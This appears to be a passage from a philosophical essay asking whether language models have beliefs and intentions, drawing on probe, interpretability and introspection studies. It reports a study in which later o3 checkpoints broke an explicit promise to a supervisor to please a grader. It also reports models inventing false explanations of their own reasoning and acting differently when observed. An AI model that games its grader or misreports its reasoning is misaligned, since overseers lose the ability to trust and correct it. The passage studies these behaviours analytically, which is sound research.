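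A later study measures stability inside models. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, begin with a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, using invented places such as Norminsk for "neither". Statements that the probe classifies as true count as the model's beliefs, and those it classifies as false count as its disbeliefs. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of a belief *P* is then:

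stability of *P* = number of other statements *x* for which *P*, given *x*, stays above the threshold for belief ÷ number of other statements *x*

Here *x* ranges over everything the model doesn't disbelieve. If there are 1,000 such statements and *P* stays above the threshold given each of 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. In the 12 open models that Dies and colleagues tested, the typical average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat.

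On its own, the strength of a model's support for a claim accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. To see whether stability mattered for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability and challenged the model about each three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 11. Movement in either direction counted, so a model that grew more confident under challenge also scored as unstable. These results, from models released between February 2024 and March 2025, are modest evidence that probes can detect something about how a model will behave.

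The study also measured coherence. Almost no pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities, but small adjustments would have made them coherent, typically between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points. Hofweber and colleagues would need more than this to show that a norm of coherence applies to the models, because a system can come close to a standard without being subject to it. Some of the coherence may also come from the probes, which were trained on labels that people had already made consistent.

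### Belief, acceptance and a log of thoughts

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods alone are too fragile to establish what a model believes. Their main example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, a term they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent and can concern any subject, so it could satisfy most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Unlike belief, acceptance depends on what is at stake. The barrister's belief should change only with the evidence, but she will stop treating her client as innocent when deciding whether to lend him money. To tell which state a model is in, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which changes its behavior.

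In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary probe gave similar results for falsehoods from instructions and falsehoods from documents. The two differed only when the researchers challenged the models. The models that had only received instructions behaved as if they had accepted the falsehood for the purposes of the task.

Friedman and Duede compare the problem to one in neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and scientists mapped the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole fish. The scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more localised signals. They then applied localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, instructions, kind of request, available tools and earlier conversation. They recommend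 looking inside a model only to test hypotheses drawn from what it does.

Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's results need interpretation, but behavioural evidence has gaps too. Block's machine would pass any test of conversation, and they acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. In such cases researchers need to look inside the system. Their argument is best read as a case for using both methods, and they don't deny that internal methods can produce important results.

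Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use for those methods in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In what he calls *thought logging*, one system would list as many as possible of another system's attitudes to propositions as they change over time. For the model booking a train from Seville, the log might record that the model believes the ministry is in Madrid, wants the woman to arrive by noon and thinks the eight o'clock is full. Ideally the log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. Nobody has such a log even for human beings, whose attitudes we infer mostly from behaviour. Chalmers would include states that resemble human beliefs and desires but differ from them in some respects.

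However, the log's designers would need to choose between contents that fit the same activations before they could write even one line. "The ministry is in Madrid" and "the user will accept that the ministry is in Madrid" may have coincided in every conversation so far. Friedman and Duede would look for situations in which the two lead the model to act differently. A function theorist would also want to know what training selected the state for, which may not be recoverable from the finished network. Chalmers allows the logging system to receive facts about a model's environment as well as its algorithm, and on Millikan's theory the system would also need the model's history.

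## Evidence on whether language models have intentions

Even a complete record of a model's beliefs would not show whether it intends anything. Intentions guide action, but so can a sentence in an atlas or a chatbot's answer, and when a reader acts on one of these, the intention is the reader's. The only cases that bear on whether a model has intentions are those in which it acts on its own output, as when it writes that someone needs a morning train to Madrid and then buys the ticket. These cases don't settle the question, because simple machines also guide themselves, and nobody thinks a washing machine intends to spin when it finishes rinsing.

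### What an intention does

Michael Bratman, who distinguished belief from acceptance, also described what intentions do that desires don't, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A woman can want to spend Friday in Madrid and also want to spend it in Seville. Once she intends to spend it in Madrid, the intention has three roles in her thinking:

- *It sets further problems.* She has to work out how to get there, as the norm of means-end coherence requires.
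- *It rules out incompatible options.* She stops considering lunch in Seville on Friday, however much she would enjoy it.
- *It persists.* She doesn't decide again every hour whether to go, but she drops the plan if she has a good reason to, such as news that her meeting is off.

We can test for these roles in the model that books a train for the woman in Seville. Looking for another train when the first is full would fit the first role. To test the second, she could also ask for a dentist's appointment in Seville that morning and see whether the model points out the clash. Dropping the search when her meeting moves to Barcelona would fit the third.

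A system might pass these tests without being conscious, so Searle would say they show only as-if intentionality. The tests carry more weight for interpretationists and for anyone who thinks a state is an intention because of what it does.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has any idea how a line of verse will end when it starts writing the line, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

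The researchers built a simplified stand-in for the network out of *features*, components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in the model itself, it ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added the features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. In the poem where they tried the alteration at each position, it worked only at the line break.

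The "rabbit" state has the direction of fit that intentions have, because it helped to bring about the ending it represented. When the researchers changed the state, the line changed to match it. A sceptic could call the state a prediction, since a network that predicts verse well has to anticipate the rhyme, but a prediction such as a weather forecast doesn't help to cause what it predicts.

The state also plays some of the roles that Bratman describes. It gave the model a problem to solve, how to get from a hungry man to a rabbit, and the model solved it with a comparison. The state persisted in that later steps drew on what the network had computed at the line break. The evidence that it ruled out alternatives is weaker, because "habit" was active at the same time.

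The model did worse at revising its plan. One poem began with a line ending in "light", which the model had followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers added "green" to the model's internal state, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet who wanted a rhyme and noticed that she was heading for "green" would have chosen another word. The test may be unfair, because forcing this state on the model may have left it little room to recover. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model sometimes improvises. The plans they did find were very small, each lasting for one line of verse.

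### Whether a model can tell what it meant to write

People can usually say whether they did something on purpose. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) introduces a study of whether models can do anything similar. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the word an accident.

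The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an odd reply. To check, the researchers added a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations at positions before the inserted word. They had obtained the pattern by asking the model to talk about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. The model then apologised less often, and in some trials it claimed to have meant "bread" and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Adding the pattern later, while the model was processing the question about its reply, didn't have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what it had been computing before the word appeared.

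The invented reasons are grounds for distrusting a model's explanations of what it does. In the March study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

In related experiments, researchers tell a model that they may have planted a thought in its activations and ask whether it notices one. At best, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traces the ability to the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was unusual without reliably identifying what it was. Their guesses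 tended to be common, concrete things. But sensing that something is unusual wouldn't alone explain the results with inserted words, because the pattern for the matching word reduced apologies more than the pattern for an unrelated word.

### Whose wishes a model serves

Plans usually serve a further aim, which is hard to identify when several aims would lead to the same behaviour. A model whose aim is to help its user and a model whose aim is a high score from its grader, the automatic process that rates its outputs, will both write good code if the grader rewards good code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

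The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, a method Slocum and colleagues had used to train a model to recommend baking cakes at 450°F. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

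Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also sided with the grader more as training went on in 14 other coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

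Attributing to the late version an aim of pleasing the grader explains why its behaviour changed with its belief about what would please the grader. This choice was often explicit in the model's written reasoning. A habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises cannot explain these results, because both copies would have had the same habit.

The experiment is better evidence of a standing aim than of an intention, because a person can want approval all her life without settling on a plan to get it. Højmark and colleagues also treat the tendency as one that can vary by setting, so a model might seek a grader's approval in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The figures also don't describe the version of o3 that the public used.

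### From board games to long projects

Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether a model has beliefs and desires depends largely on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find some evidence of the necessary plans in how models play games, but don't consider it decisive.

In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in detail, Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes applied to its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, but no reason to think it was trying to win.

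Longer tasks are a harder test of stability. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, not how long it takes the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

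Success on long tasks is relevant because it can depend on a model correcting its own mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Without correcting itself, the model would complete only about 13% of such tasks. To complete half of them, it would have to get more than 99.6% of the steps right or find and repair its mistakes. Repairing a mistake means comparing what has happened with what the task requires, then continuing towards the same goal. The roles Bratman gives intentions would lead us to expect this behaviour from something that has an intention, so it strengthens the case that Goldstein and Levinstein left open.

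A simpler explanation of the persistence is that the instructions remain in the text the model processes at every step. But depending on a text doesn't rule out an intention, since a forgetful man who works from a list still intends to finish the job. Whether the model has an intention depends on how it treats the text. If it would drop a half-finished project for any other goal that somebody pasted into its notes, the text alone would explain the persistence.

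Finishing a task also tests persistence more than revision, because a model can succeed without giving up a goal. Models do less well when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

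These failures are mostly evidence that the models lack skill. An architect who designs a useless house still intended to design a house. The failures would be evidence against intentions if they happened because the models lost track of what they were doing, but we can't tell from a success rate why an attempt failed.

### Goals that come from someone else

One objection is that a model has no goals of its own, only those of the people who instruct it. The woman in Seville wants to reach the ministry, but on this view the model doesn't intend to get her there any more than the train does.

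A clerk in a travel agency also works towards her customers' goals. She may not care whether this customer ever reaches the ministry, but she intends to find a train that arrives before noon. She also forms intentions the customer never had, such as trying the 7:30 when the 8:00 is full. Employees spend much of their work pursuing goals that other people set, so where a goal comes from can't settle whether whoever pursues it has intentions. A model that has to find its own way through a long project is like the clerk in this respect, not the train.

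The critics can reply that the clerk had her own reason for taking on the customer's goal. She wants her wages, and she could refuse the job or resign. This is a real difference, and if intending requires having one's own reasons for adopting a goal, working out the means isn't enough to show that a model intends anything. Models refuse some requests, but critics will say that developers trained them to. However, people also get many of their reasons from their upbringing, so acquiring a reason through training doesn't by itself show that the reason belongs to someone else.

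The o3 experiment is harder for the critics to explain. The late version sided with the grader even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else, so it wasn't taking its goal from the people it thought were in charge. Acting against everyone's wishes doesn't by itself show that a system has a goal, since a badly adjusted boiler can do that by overheating a house. But the model also changed its conduct when it acquired a new belief about what would earn a reward, whereas the boiler does nothing different when it gets new information about what would produce more heat. Attributing a goal to the model therefore explains more than attributing one to the boiler would.

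### Sampling and choosing

The software that runs a language model often picks the next token at random, so the model may give two different answers to the same prompt. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation isn't choice, because nothing in the process endorses either answer or commits to it. In his comparison, someone who deliberately deceives a friend is open to blame, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure usually isn't.

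Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but the case for intentions doesn't rely on randomness. In the study of the rabbit couplet, the model produced its most likely token at every step, so chance played no part in the ending. Even when the software draws tokens at random, the draw often affects only the wording. For example, if a model has found that a train arrives too late, the draw might determine whether its next sentence begins with "That" or "This", but the sentence would rule out the train either way.

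Sometimes the draw does decide what happens. Suppose trains at eight and half past eight would suit the woman equally well, and the model's probabilities are evenly divided between them. A person choosing between the two might toss a coin. She would then intend to take whichever train the toss selected and would plan her breakfast around it, even though the coin had no intentions. Similarly, we can ask whether a model that has drawn "eight" goes on to plan for the eight o'clock train.

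Keshet extends his argument to models that reason before they answer, saying that a system may generate several solutions and return the most frequent one without treating any of them as better supported. That fairly describes taking a vote among answers, but it is less convincing when a model rejects a train *because* it arrives at ten past twelve, too late for the meeting, and would have accepted it if the meeting had been at one. Keshet would say that the model still doesn't recognise the late arrival *as* a reason. He also says that developers use sampling only after training, but in reward training a model samples answers and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well, so sampling is part of how the model comes to favour some courses of action over others.

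Keshet's conclusion concerns moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. A dog may intend to dig up a bone in a neighbour's garden, but nobody holds it morally responsible. Models could likewise have intentions while the responsibility stays with developers and users, as Keshet thinks it should. His argument that models have no intentions relies on Searle's claim that their outputs have only derived intentionality, so it can't independently support that claim.

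### Whether anything in a model causes its own fulfilment

Unlike Bratman's roles, Searle's theory requires an intention to represent itself as causing what fulfils it. A bidder who intends to raise her arm therefore hasn't carried out her intention if her neighbour lifts the arm for her.

The couplets come closest of these results to meeting this condition. The "rabbit" state helped produce a line ending in "rabbit" by shaping the words before it, not by an accident like the bidder's nervous spasm. This satisfies the requirement that the state cause what it represents. But Searle also requires the state to represent that causing, and as far as anyone has shown, the features for "rabbit" represent only a word and its place in the line.

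The experiment with inserted words only seems to supply what is missing, because the model's answer depended on whether its earlier state matched the word, not on whether that state had produced it. When a model disowns "bread", it behaves like the bidder, who knows that she didn't raise her arm herself. But when the researchers added the pattern for bread, the model claimed the word, even though they, and not the pattern, had put it there. This doesn't prove that models lack intentions of Searle's kind, because a bidder might make the same mistake if her neighbour lifted her arm just as she was about to raise it.

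Since Searle attributes intentions to animals, he can't require a creature to have explicit thoughts about causation. He might require only that it treat an outcome differently when its own efforts caused it. Researchers could test an agent for this by having another program buy the woman's ticket while the agent was still trying to buy it. An agent that met this requirement would stop searching but wouldn't record the purchase as its own.

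The other results don't identify a state that could meet the condition. Højmark and colleagues altered a belief and showed that the choice changed with it, but they didn't find a state that represented breaking the promise and brought it about. METR counts finished tasks, regardless of what happened inside the model. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's couplet experiment to an agent at work. They would look for a state that represents the agent's next step, change it, and see whether the rest of the project changes to fit. If it did, Searle could still deny that the state was an intention by appealing to consciousness or the causal powers of the brain, but not by claiming that the state failed to cause what it represented.
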